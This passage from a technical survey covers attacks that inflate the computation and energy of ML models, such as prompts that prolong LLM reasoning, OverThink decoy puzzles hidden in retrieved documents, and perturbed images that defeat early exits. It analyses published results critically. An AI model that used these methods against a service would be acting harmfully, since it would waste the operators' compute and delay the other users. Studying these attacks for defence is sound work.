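$$L_{\text{gen}} = \min\{L_{\text{cap}},\; K - L_{\text{in}},\; L_{\text{stop}}\}$$

where $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the limit set by the operator, $K$ is the most text the model can handle at once, $L_{\text{in}}$ is the length of the prompt, and $L_{\text{stop}}$ is where the model would end by itself. An attacker can raise only $L_{\text{stop}}$. Once it exceeds the other two, a cleverer prompt adds nothing.

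### Moving the prompts to other models

An attacker often can't see the target's parameters but may know which public model it was derived from. Dong and colleagues therefore crafted prompts on one model and tested them on related models. Prompts made on a base model lengthened the answers of chat models derived from it by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times, according to the paper's summary, though the two measured cases were 1.4 and 2.2. Prompts transferred between chat models with the same base lengthened answers more, by 2.8 and 3.6 times.

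Engorgio prompts didn't work on unrelated models. Liu and colleagues sent them to ten newer models without using those models' parameters. Of three sets of prompts, the one with the highest average used 731 tokens, fewer than the 1,158 that the same models used for simple factual questions.

Newer models' answers seem harder to prolong this way, even when the attacker has the model's parameters. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran Engorgio against three reasoning models on three sets of mathematics questions and found increases of only 1.2 to 3.6 times. The difference may be partly because they attached the crafted text to a question, while Dong and colleagues normally sent it alone.

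### Inducing repetition

A short prompt has less control over when an answer ends as the answer gets longer. Repetition can get around this because each repeated phrase makes another repetition more likely. In *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (2024), Geiping, Stein and colleagues optimised a prompt to make the model begin its answer by repeating a greeting 24 times. The attacker has to control only this opening, after which the model may keep repeating the greeting.

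*LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) optimises prompts that lead the model into a loop, where its predictions become so certain that random sampling rarely breaks the pattern. The paper reports that answers from 12 open models reached over 90% of the maximum length, compared with about 20% for earlier methods. Optimising one prompt on several models together improved transfer, raising the attack's success on the commercial models DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by around 40%.

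These percentages measure how much of the limit an answer fills, so they aren't amplification factors. An answer that fills 90% of a 1,000-token limit is 4.5 times the usual length if answers normally run to 200 tokens, but 1.8 times if they normally run to 500. An attack that makes the model repeat itself is also easy to spot in the output, unlike one that makes it ramble.

### Reasoning models

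A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Operators often hide these steps from the user, but the model still has to generate every token in them. Since hard problems legitimately need thousands of such tokens, an attacker can prolong the reasoning just by making the task seem to need more work, without preventing the model from stopping.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) prolongs a model's reasoning with decoy problems. The attacker hides a long puzzle in a web page or document that an application will pass to its model along with a user's question. The model works on both the puzzle and the question, and may still answer the user correctly. The paper reports up to 18 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of questions and up to 46 times as many on another.

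Effects were smaller in later comparisons. Miao and colleagues tested four versions of OverThink on three models and three sets of questions, and average output changed by factors of 0.5 to 7. Mou, Ni and colleagues (2026) report average factors of 0.8 to 3.2 for five models in *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking*, although the output for one question grew from 124 tokens to 17,483, a factor of 141. These studies used different models and documents from the original, so they don't refute its figures, but they suggest that the largest ones are unusual.

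#### ThinkTrap: using only the length of the reply

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can only send prompts and count the tokens in the replies. Searching all possible prompts this way would be impractical, because if each token corresponds to a list of 4,096 numbers, as in many models, a 20-token prompt has 81,920 numbers to adjust. Their attack, ThinkTrap, adjusts only 20 numbers. A fixed random matrix expands them to the full size, and the software replaces each resulting list with the nearest token in a public model's vocabulary. The search keeps the candidates that drew the longest replies, concentrates new candidates around them and repeats.

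The paper tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2, and counted an attack as successful when the reply reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. On four of the models, reaching that limit took a total of only 10,000 generated tokens, which cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek R1 and 10 cents on Gemini.

That budget has room for only two full-length replies, so the search can hardly have done much optimising before it succeeded. A reply of 4,096 tokens is also ordinary for a reasoning model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 used an average of 6,407 tokens on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that were not designed to prolong its reasoning. The small budget therefore reflects how long these models usually reason as much as it reflects the strength of the attack.

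ThinkTrap's prompts also transferred poorly. Other Llama models produced fewer than 800 tokens in response to prompts made for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers. Those prompts worked much better on models from other families trained on the same answers, so the weakness seems to come from that training rather than the network's design.

#### ReasoningBomb: two ratios that measure different things

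Liu and colleagues trained one language model to write short puzzles that keep other models reasoning for a long time. The obvious reward for the puzzle writer would be the length of the victim's answer. But the better the puzzles become, the longer each test takes, and in one series of tests the time per puzzle rose from 23 to 191 seconds. They therefore trained a small network to predict the length from the victim's internal activations just after it has read the puzzle. The reward is

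$$R = r_{\text{len}} + w\, r_{\text{div}}$$

where $r_{\text{len}}$ is the predicted length on a logarithmic scale, $r_{\text{div}}$ is higher for puzzles that differ from others in the same batch, and $w$ sets how much variety counts. Without the second term, the writer ended up producing almost the same puzzle every time. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.56 with the true lengths on new puzzles, which is far from exact but enough to tell which of two puzzles would take longer about 71% of the time.

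The table shows the average number of tokens generated for the version that limits puzzles to 128 tokens. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleBench | AIME 2024 | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 4,253 | 9,591 | 19,015 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 1,505 | 2,222 | 9,746 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 2,411 | 11,534 | 20,930 |
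| DeepSeek R1 | 791 | 6,407 | 18,136 | 20,195 |
| Average of all ten models | 1,158 | 4,267 | 11,926 | 17,096 |

The paper's headline ratio of 286.7 is the 17,096 generated tokens divided by the puzzle's length, about 60 tokens. It compares a request's output with its own input, so it isn't an amplification factor. The paper reports an increase of 6 to 7 times over ordinary requests.

Ordinary requests also have high output-to-input ratios. The AIME problems, for example, have a ratio of 97. A higher ratio can also accompany a weaker attack. A version of ReasoningBomb with longer puzzles produced more output, 18,759 tokens, but its ratio was only 104 because the puzzles averaged 181 tokens. Since processing input takes so little compute, this version almost certainly cost the operator more despite its lower ratio.

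The factor of 6 to 7 also depends on which ordinary questions are used for comparison. The baseline here is the average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench, about 2,700 tokens. For the puzzles in the table, the factor is 14.8 against SimpleQA alone, 4.0 against SimpleBench and 1.4 against AIME. These puzzles would look like slightly heavy use to an operator whose customers mostly ask competition-level questions.

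The same choice affects estimates of harm. In a simulation where 10% of requests were malicious and answers could have up to 32,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues found that the attackers took up 64.3% of the computing time. If a share $r$ of requests each cost $a$ times as much as an ordinary one, their share of the total is

$$\frac{ra}{ra + (1 - r)}$$

A result of 64.3% corresponds to $a \approx 16$, close to the value from the comparison with simple factual questions. The attackers would take 41% with $a = 6.3$ and about 13% with $a = 1.4$.

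### Roles and self-doubt: the attacks of 2026

Two papers from the second half of 2026 describe attacks that prolong the answer to a question someone might ask, instead of replacing the question with a puzzle.

RolePlay, Mou and colleagues' July attack, puts a character description before the question. One language model analyses the task, and another writes a character to suit it, such as an anxious beginner who keeps rechecking each step. The target model tends to stay in character in both its reasoning and its visible answer. The attacker needs only prompt access to the target.

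The tests used 210 questions on mathematics, programming and general tasks. These are the average numbers of generated tokens:

| Model | Original question | With RolePlay | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,936 | 14,785 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4,017 | 22,270 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,445 | 22,510 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 699 | 2,230 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3,340 | 8,478 | 2.5 |

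The paper also reports a maximum factor of 207.64, for a single question on DeepSeek-V4-Pro whose answer grew from 106 tokens to 22,010. The factor is so large because the original answer was so short, and the attacked answer is no longer than the average for that model.

The attack added 22,000 to 24,000 tokens to the output on each of two sets of questions, although the relative increases were very different. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, output rose from 1,366 to 23,679 tokens, about 17 times as many. On AIME problems, it rose from 14,045 to 37,546 tokens, about 2.7 times as many.

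The measured increase also depends on how it is averaged. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the average answer under attack is 8.2 times as long as the average original answer. Averaging the ratios for individual questions instead gives 55.5, because a few questions with very short original answers dominate the average.

The role-play character in RolePlay makes a typical prompt two to four times as long, so the attack's inputs aren't quite of ordinary size. But processing the longer prompt accounts for little of the extra computation. On Qwen 3.5 Plus, the prompt grew by about 850 tokens and the output by over 18,000.

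Chatter Attack, which Miao and colleagues published in November, adds a crafted 20-token prefix to the question. Its main objective is to make the model open its answer with a short phrase expressing doubt. A short target is easier to reach than thousands of separate positions without an ending, and a doubtful opening tends to lead to more checking. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{IA}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{GE}}$$

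The first term rewards the doubtful opening. The second makes the model give more weight to that opening whenever it later writes a word such as "wait" or "however", and the third makes its predictions less certain throughout. The first term alone raised the average length on GSM8K to 8,088 tokens, and all three raised it to 13,346.

That last figure gives the paper's headline factor of 31.5. It comes from one small model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's answers. The model normally used 424 tokens on these questions and was limited to 16,384, so the largest possible factor was 38.7. On the other two sets of mathematics questions, the same model's output grew by factors of 7.5 and 18. The factors were between 4.9 and 8.1 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and between 1.7 and 3.3 for QwQ-32B.

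The crafted prefix doesn't always lengthen the answer much more than a plain request does. Miao and colleagues also tried instructions that ask for an exhaustive answer. On GSM8K, these made QwQ-32B write 2.7 times as much as usual, compared with 3.3 times for the prefix. On the small Qwen model, the instructions made the output 2.1 times as long as usual, and the prefix made it 31.5 times as long.

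Chatter Attack usually lowers accuracy too, because a model that reaches the limit may never give its answer. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 16.4%. Users would probably complain about such a drop before the operator noticed the higher computing bill.

The paper includes a version of the attack that doesn't require access to the model's parameters, and this version reached a factor of 18.5. It still scores each candidate by the probabilities the model assigns to particular tokens, which popular commercial services typically don't reveal, according to Li and colleagues.

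### Images and video that lengthen the text

A vision-language model takes a picture, usually with a question, and generates text about it. An attacker can adjust the pixels directly and doesn't need the blended tokens that Engorgio relies on.

Attacks that prolong a model's output predate today's models. *NICGSlowDown* (2022), which has the same first author as NMTSloth, attacked captioning systems in which one network encoded the picture and a recurrent network, an older type of model, wrote the caption. The attack altered the picture slightly to make the end-of-sequence token less probable at each step. The paper reports that this increased running time by up to 484%, to 5.8 times the original.

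Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) brought this to large models in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*. Their attacker knows the parameters and minimises three terms:

- The first is the average probability of the end-of-sequence token over all positions, as in Engorgio.
- The second measures how far each prediction is from giving every token the same probability. Lowering it makes the output less predictable, so the model is less likely to follow its usual short caption to the end.
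- The third rewards variety among the network's internal representations of the tokens it generates, which steers it away from a tidy, compact description.

The method changes the balance between these terms during optimisation because they would otherwise compete. The resulting images made the generated text 7.87 times as long for MS-COCO photographs and 8.56 times as long for ImageNet photographs.

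As with reasoning models, the relative increase depends heavily on the baseline. A caption that grows from 30 tokens to 250 becomes over eight times as long, but it is still much shorter than the average answer to a SimpleQA question in the table above. Time and energy rise proportionally less than length, because the model has to process the picture before it writes anything, and the attack doesn't prolong that step.

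The effect is much smaller when the attacker has no access to the model's parameters. *VLMInferSlow* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how to change the picture by sending the model many slightly different versions and comparing the replies. It reports that this increases computation by at most 128%, to about 2.3 times the original amount.

Attacking each video frame separately is impractical, and models that combine many frames tend to dilute a change to any one of them. *VidDoS* (2026) therefore trains a universal perturbation, much as Phantom Sponges did for object detectors. The perturbation steers the model towards a long target text, and its training penalises refusals and early endings. The paper reports over 205 times as many tokens and over 15 times the usual running time.

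If those two figures came from the same test and every token took equally long, generating the ordinary answer would have taken only about 7% as long as processing the video. When a model normally replies with a word or two, an attack can multiply the number of tokens by much more than it multiplies the total time.

### What is known about commercial services

Several of these attacks lengthened the answers of commercial models, though some models were more susceptible than others. Under ReasoningBomb, GPT-5 generated about half as many tokens as Claude 4.5 or Gemini 3.

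None of these experiments shows that a commercial service slowed down for its other users, and testing that would have meant attacking the service. Li and colleagues sent commercial providers only a limited number of trial prompts and ran their load tests on their own machines. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model running on four older desktop GPUs received ten crafted prompts a minute and could produce answers of up to 32,768 tokens. The waiting time grew steadily, and after about 80 prompts the caches of the unfinished answers had filled the memory and requests began to fail.

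Lowering the limit to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference to this server. It still slowed down at a limit of 256 and stayed stable only at 128. Ten answers a minute amount to about 43 tokens per second at a limit of 256 and 21 at a limit of 128, so the highest rate the server could sustain is probably between the two. A large data centre has far more capacity, and the same ten prompts a minute would be a negligible part of its normal traffic.

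Dong and colleagues ran StableLM on servers rented from Hugging Face, with 10 to 100 simulated users. When 5% to 10% of these users sent Engorgio prompts, the others waited much longer in the queue, although their answers took no longer to generate. This is good evidence about small services with fixed capacity, which are also the most likely to run a public model whose parameters an attacker can download.

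Who loses money depends on how the service charges. Under a flat subscription, the provider pays for the extra tokens. If customers pay per token, an attacker who sends the prompts pays for the extra tokens, so the attack makes more sense when someone else's application sends the prompts, as in OverThink, and the application's owner gets the bill.

### Small language models on phones

The evidence for phones is mostly indirect, because the attacks in this section ran on servers or through online services. However, the battery test of the translation model T5, described above, is a direct measurement.

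Small models are vulnerable too. OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters and would fit easily on a phone, generated its maximum of 2,048 tokens on every run with an Engorgio prompt, three times the length of its ordinary output. ThinkTrap also worked on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, although it needed a larger budget there.

The time and energy the attack would use on a phone depend mainly on the app's output limit. A hypothetical phone that generates 10 tokens per second at 5 watts would need 10 seconds and 50 joules for a 100-token summary. A 4,096-token answer would take nearly seven minutes and about 2,050 joules, or 4% of a 15 watt-hour battery. With a limit of 300 tokens, the longest answer would take 30 seconds.

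On a phone, the owner normally writes the prompts, so an outsider would have to place the crafted content in something that the app passes to the model, such as a message, a web page or a photograph. However, an app that runs its model on the phone has to store the parameters there. An attacker who extracts them from a copy of the app has the detailed knowledge of the model that Engorgio and Verbose Images require.

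## Networks that decide how much to compute: inputs that prevent an early stop

A language model normally runs its whole network for every token. Some classifiers run only part of the network when an input looks easy. An attacker can cancel this saving by making every input look difficult, but can't force more computation per input than running the whole network takes.

### How a network stops early

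An early-exit network has small extra classifiers, called exits, attached at several depths. Each exit gives every class a probability, and the highest of these is the exit's confidence. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the network returns that class and skips the remaining layers:

```
function classify(image, threshold):
    x = image
    for each exit, from shallowest to deepest:
        x = run the layers between the previous exit and this one on x
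        p = class probabilities at this exit
        if highest value in p >= threshold:
            return most probable class
    return most probable class at the last exit
```

Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive AI*, built a version of MobileNetV2 with four exits for the GAP9, a low-power chip for battery-powered devices. The exits come after about 11%, 30%, 55% and 100% of the network's operations. An average test image took 185 million operations instead of the ordinary network's 313 million. Time fell from 49 to 35 milliseconds and energy from 2.1 to 1.6 millijoules, while accuracy dropped by about 1%.

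Other networks use entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and stop when it is low enough. Evenly spread probabilities give both low confidence and high entropy, so they prevent an early stop under either rule.

### The full network sets the ceiling

Suppose that 80% of inputs stop at the first exit, at a cost of 1, and the rest run through the whole network, at a cost of 4. The mean cost is

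$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.6$$

An attack that forces every input through the whole network raises the mean to 4, an amplification factor of 2.5. A single easy input can cost four times as much as before, but a hard one already costs the maximum. In general,

$$AF \le \frac{C_{\text{full}}}{\bar{C}}$$

where $C_{\text{full}}$ is the cost of running every layer and exit, and $\bar{C}$ is the mean cost of ordinary inputs. The ceiling is higher when the exits save more. If 95% of inputs stopped early, the mean would be 1.15 and the ceiling about 3.5.

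In the GAP9 network, the extra exits add 1.9% to the full computation, so an image that passes them all without stopping takes about 319 million operations. An attack can therefore increase the number of operations by a factor of at most 319/185, or about 1.7. It can increase energy use by a factor of at most about 1.3, because the exits saved 24% of the energy but 41% of the operations.

Many papers in this area report how much of the saving an attack undoes:

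$$\frac{C_{\text{attack}} - \bar{C}}{C_{\text{full}} - \bar{C}}$$

In the example above, an attack that raises the mean from 1.6 to 2.8 undoes half the saving and has an amplification factor of 1.75. A result of 100% means the network has lost its whole saving, though its computation may have increased by much less than 100%.

*ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) presented the first attack on the energy use of adaptive networks, and reports that the attack undid up to 100% of the saving from adaptive computation. One target was SkipNet, which skips blocks of layers instead of stopping early. According to *GradAuto* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), ILFO undid more than 80% of SkipNet's saving. If SkipNet normally saves half of its computation, undoing 80% of that saving multiplies the computation it performs by 1.8.

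*EREBA* (Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger effect from a later black-box attack, in which crafted inputs can increase adaptive networks' energy use by 2,000%, a factor of 21. For skipped layers alone to explain this, the original input would have to use less than 5% of the full network's energy. An unusually easy input might use that little, but the average input to a network that saves half its computation would not.

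### DeepSloth: making every exit unsure

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, first tried existing attacks that make a classifier give the wrong label. Many of these made early-exit networks stop sooner, because a confident prediction at an exit ends the computation even when it is wrong. One attack reduced a MobileNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 3%, and the network stopped earlier on the altered images than on the originals.

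Their own attack, DeepSloth, makes the exits uncertain. With $m$ classes, it pushes every probability at every early exit towards $1/m$ by minimising

$$\sum_{i} \text{CE}\left(F_i(x + v),\, \bar{y}\right)$$

where $x$ is the image, $v$ the change to it, $F_i$ the output of exit $i$, and $\bar{y}$ the flat target. CE is the cross-entropy between the two, as in Engorgio's objective. Each pixel can change by at most 3% of the brightness range. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.8, for example, an exit that gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 stops the computation, while one that gives every class about 0.1 lets it continue.

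Hong and colleagues measured the result with a score they call efficacy. They plotted the share of images that had left the network against the share of the full computation used, and took the area under the curve. The score is roughly 1 minus the mean share of the full computation used per image, so a score of 0.77 means that an average image uses about 23% of the full computation.

These are the results with thresholds that cost the networks at most 5% of their accuracy:

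| Images | Network | Efficacy, ordinary | Efficacy, attacked | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSDNet | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 0.83 | 0.01 | 87% | 12% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MSDNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 55% | 7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 57% | 6% |

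The attack disabled nearly all the early exits, so it added more computation where the exits had been saving more. Judging by the scores, computation for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 rose from about 23% to 99% of the full amount, a factor of roughly 4. On Tiny ImageNet, the same type of network already used about 61% before the attack, so the factor was only about 1.6.

The loss of accuracy is large enough for an operator to notice, but flattening the probabilities doesn't have to cause it. If the correct class has a probability of 0.19 and each of the other nine has 0.09, the label is still correct but the confidence is far too low for an early stop. Hong and colleagues tested a version of DeepSloth that slightly favours the correct label. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, it kept accuracy at 81% and still reduced efficacy to 0.02.

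Crafting a separate perturbation for each image takes the attacker more computation than the victim wastes. A universal perturbation, which is applied to every image, avoids this but has a weaker effect. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, it reduced efficacy from 0.77 to 0.62, which implies about 1.7 times the usual computation.

Images crafted on one network also had limited effect on others. Those crafted on MSDNet reduced VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63, while those crafted on VGG-16 reduced MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.87. The MSDNet images also cut a SkipNet's saving from about 50% to 32% of the full computation, so it did about 1.4 times as much computation as before. Its accuracy fell from about 94% to 37%.

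There is also some evidence that the method transfers from images to text. The survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues includes SAME, an attack on text classifiers with early exits. Like the attacks on image models, it is meant to keep the model from stopping at an exit.

### When the remaining layers are in the cloud

A device that is too small for the whole network can run the layers up to the first exit and send only uncertain inputs to a server. An attack on that exit then causes extra transmissions as well as extra computation.

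Hong and colleagues tested this arrangement by splitting MSDNet at its first exit. The part on the device normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images to the cloud, but under the DeepSloth attack it sent 96% and 99.97%. Based on the researchers' estimate of 11 milliseconds per round trip to a nearby Amazon server, the attack raised the average network delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to about 11 on Tiny ImageNet.

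The paper summarises this as a latency amplification of 1.5 to 5 times, but that compares the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker took to craft each image. Relative to the usual network delay, the factor was about 20 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet. If a device normally sends a share $q$ of its inputs to the cloud, an attack can multiply the number of transmissions by at most $1/q$, so the possible relative increase is largest for devices that rarely send inputs.

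For a battery-powered device, the extra transmissions may matter more than the delay. *Energy-Aware Multi-Exit TinyML for Smart Zero-Energy Devices* (Jahanbazi, Ashraf and colleagues, 2026) cites a battery-free camera that used about 83% of its energy to transmit raw images. DeepSloth's experiment estimated network delay but didn't measure radio energy.

#### GateDrain: delays for other users

The device and the cloud can also run two separate models. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies a small image classifier on an Nvidia Jetson computer, backed by a larger classifier on a cloud GPU. The small model takes 1.3 milliseconds per image and the large one takes 27.4. The device keeps the small model's answer only if the probabilities of its top two classes differ by at least 0.72. Otherwise it uses the large model.

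Their white-box attack narrows this lead by changing each pixel by up to 8/255. It increased the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, and a limit of 1/255 produced almost the same result. The average computing time per image rose from 13.9 to 28.7 milliseconds.

Other users can face a much larger delay because they share the cloud server. In the main test, devices produced 50 images per second, of which about 23 normally needed the cloud. The server could process 36.5 per second. If the attacker controlled half of the images and forced all of those to the cloud, the server received

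$$25 \times 0.46 + 25 \times 1 = 36.5$$

images per second and had no spare capacity. The 99th-percentile delay for other users' cloud requests, which only the slowest 1% exceed, rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds. It reached 834 milliseconds when the attacker controlled 40% of the images.

Gu and colleagues simulated this queue using processing times they measured on the GPU. The roughly tenfold increase in delay depends on the server already being fairly busy. When 40 images arrived per second instead of 50, the delay rose by a factor of 2.7, and with 30 it rose by a factor of 1.6. The simulation also used only one server, which processed images one at a time. A service that can process images in batches or add servers may handle the extra load better.

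An attacker who knew less about the model, and could see only whether the device used the cloud, still raised the share of images sent there to 88.5% by trying up to 30 random patterns per image. An attacker who can choose the images may not need to alter them. Nearly half of the ordinary images already went to the cloud, so a batch of eight random ones contained at least one such image over 99% of the time.

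Monitoring accuracy might not reveal this attack as readily as it would reveal DeepSloth. The small model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 28.8%, but the large model produced the answer for nearly all the attacked images, and its accuracy on them fell only from 90.6% to 82.4%.

### Vision transformers that drop image patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and processes them together through a series of blocks. Some versions save computation by dropping patches that seem uninformative, such as plain background. A-ViT keeps a running score for each patch and drops the patch when its score passes a threshold. ATS samples patches according to how much attention the network gives them, so a few patches with high attention can keep the rest from being selected. AdaViT uses small decision networks to choose which patches to keep and which parts of each block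 to run.

DeepSloth's approach of flattening class probabilities doesn't directly control these choices. In *DeSparsify*, Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote a different objective for each method. Their attack keeps A-ViT's scores low, spreads ATS's attention evenly and pushes AdaViT's decisions towards "keep". A further term preserves the original label. These are the results for changes crafted separately for each image, in billions of operations:

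| Method | Ordinary image | Attacked image | Nothing dropped | Saving undone | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATS | 3.09 | 4.20 | 4.60 | 74% | 1.36 |
| AdaViT | 2.25 | 3.27 | 4.60 | 44% | 1.45 |
| A-ViT | 3.57 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 100% | 1.29 |

A-ViT lost its entire saving in operations but had the smallest amplification factor, because it had saved the least to begin with. Operations in ATS increased by 36%, although the paper describes the 74% figure as the increase. Accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points.

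Yehezkel and colleagues measured the effect on a GPU only for ATS, because the other two methods, as implemented, set unwanted patches to zero without removing them from the computation. The attack raised energy per image from 2,663 to 4,595 millijoules, a factor of 1.72. The same transformer uses 3,020 millijoules when it drops no patches, so an attack can push energy above that of the full network when the saving mechanism itself adds work. The paper mentions a small overhead from selecting patches, but this hardly seems enough to explain using 52% more energy than the full transformer. Time rose only from 12.8 to 13.8 milliseconds.

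*SlowFormer* (Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues) used a single 64 × 64 pixel square that covers 8% of the image and works on many different pictures. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) compares SlowFormer's results with DeSparsify's. The square raised A-ViT's computation from 3.70 to 4.60 billion operations, which undid 100% of the savings, and ATS's from 3.10 to 4.00 billion, which undid 60%. For AdaViT, it undid about 40%.

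Navaneet and colleagues argue that a square is more practical than changing every pixel, because an attacker doesn't have to intercept the image between the camera and the processor. However, they pasted the square in digitally and counted operations without measuring power. A square can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 88.5% to 4.6% with ATS when Yehezkel and colleagues tried one of the same size.

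### Early exits on microcontrollers and solar-powered sensors

Early exits suit small devices because they save energy without requiring several models in memory. Jahanbazi and colleagues built a person detector with two exits that runs on a microcontroller, powered by solar energy stored in a capacitor. They report that it uses about 29.6% less energy than an earlier energy-aware design with a single exit.

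They also give a bound for the worst case:

$$e \le e_2 \le e + \delta$$

Here $e$ is the energy the ordinary fixed network uses for one image, $e_2$ is the energy used when an image reaches the second exit, and $\delta$ is the small amount the first exit adds. If the exits accounted for the whole 29.6% saving, forcing every image to the end would multiply average energy by about 1/0.704, or 1.4, plus the small overhead.

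Crupi and colleagues describe an earlier solar-powered classifier with a larger difference in energy use between its two exits. It used 19.8 millijoules for an image that stopped at the first exit and 63.7 millijoules for one that reached the second, about 3.2 times as much. The ratio is safer to rely on than the absolute figures, because the power and running time given for the first exit multiply to about 9 joules. The early exit reduced operations by 43.9% on average, so an attack that sent every input to the second exit could raise mean computation by a factor of at most 1.8.

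A factor of 1.4 or 1.8 is small beside the increases for language models, but an energy-harvesting device may have little energy to spare. The increase could leave a device short of energy if it was designed around the average image. A device that stores enough energy for the fixed network can handle an attacked image almost as well, though it loses the benefit of its early exits.

These microcontroller factors are upper limits calculated from savings on ordinary images, not measurements of attacks. DeSparsify measured energy on a desktop GPU, and the GateDrain experiment used a Jetson, which is far more powerful than a microcontroller. DeepSloth and SlowFormer report no microcontroller energy measurements either.

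The same calculation would apply to a wearable or microphone model with early exits if an attacker can find readings that keep its confidence too low to stop early.

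## Wearable and phone sensor models: what has been tested

A watch or phone that recognises its owner's movements usually runs a small model on short stretches of sensor readings, called windows. UCI HAR, a widely used public dataset for this task, contains recordings from phones that volunteers wore at the waist. The phone's accelerometer and gyroscope measured acceleration along three axes and rotation about them 50 times a second. Each 2.56-second window holds 128 readings from each of six channels, or 768 numbers. The model labels each window as walking, walking upstairs, walking downstairs, sitting, standing or lying down.

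### One window in, one label out

A typical neural network for this job slides small filters along the window, applies ReLU, repeats this a few times and combines the results into a score for each activity. Suppose the first layer has 32 filters, each covering five consecutive readings from all six channels. Each filter fits in 124 positions, so the layer needs 124 × 32 × 5 × 6 = 119,040 multiplications, whether the wearer is asleep or running.

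The table shows which of the four attack mechanisms apply to such a network and what limits their effect:

| Mechanism | Does a fixed-window activity recogniser have it? | Limit on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| More candidate boxes | No, it gives one label per window | No effect |
| More tokens | No, it generates no text | No effect |
| No early stop | Only if the designer added an early exit or a second model | Cost of running everything, divided by the average cost |
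| Fewer zeros | Yes, if it uses ReLU and the device skips zeros | Cost without skipping, divided by the average cost |

Other kinds of activity recogniser give an attacker even less opportunity to increase energy use or latency. Recurrent networks process the readings one after another, but the length of the window fixes the number of steps. Their usual activation functions, sigmoid and tanh, rarely output exactly zero, so a chip can skip few calculations. Some devices use a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the readings. An unusual window may require a few more tests, but never more than the number on the tree's longest path.

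Designs that combine a cheap model with a more expensive one leave more room for an attack. *Two-stage Human Activity Recognition on Microcontrollers with Decision Trees and CNNs* (2022) describes a system in which a decision tree handles the easy cases and a neural network runs only when needed. This used up to 67.7% less energy per window than running the network every time, with the same accuracy. In the best case, then, the average window used 32.3% of the network's energy. An attacker who made every window reach the network could multiply average energy by about

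$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.677} \approx 3.1$$

plus the small cost of the tree. The attacker might not have to craft any readings, because an ordinary activity that the tree passes on to the network would have the same effect. For the same reason, the saving for any one owner depends on how that person spends the day.

### Whether microcontrollers skip zeros

Many wearables and battery-powered sensors run their models on a microcontroller, a small, cheap chip that combines a processor with its own memory. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware*, a review by Saha, Sandha and Srivastava (2022), lists 2 to 1,024 kilobytes of working memory and 0.1 to 0.3 watts of power for such chips, compared with 4 gigabytes and 8 watts for a phone's processor. The specialised accelerators that skip zeros are uncommon in such low-end hardware, so it matters whether ordinary microcontroller software skips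 zeros.

The standard software generally doesn't skip multiplications by zero. *Lightweight Software Kernels and Hardware Extensions for Efficient Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes CMSIS-NN, Arm's library of neural-network routines for the widely used Cortex-M microcontrollers, as using dense convolutions, which carry out every multiplication. An input that produces fewer zeros therefore adds no multiplications.

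The paper's own routines skip zeros only among the weights. They work with networks in which a developer has kept just one weight in every group of four, eight or 16, and they load only the activations those weights need. The sensor readings therefore can't change how many multiplications the chip performs.

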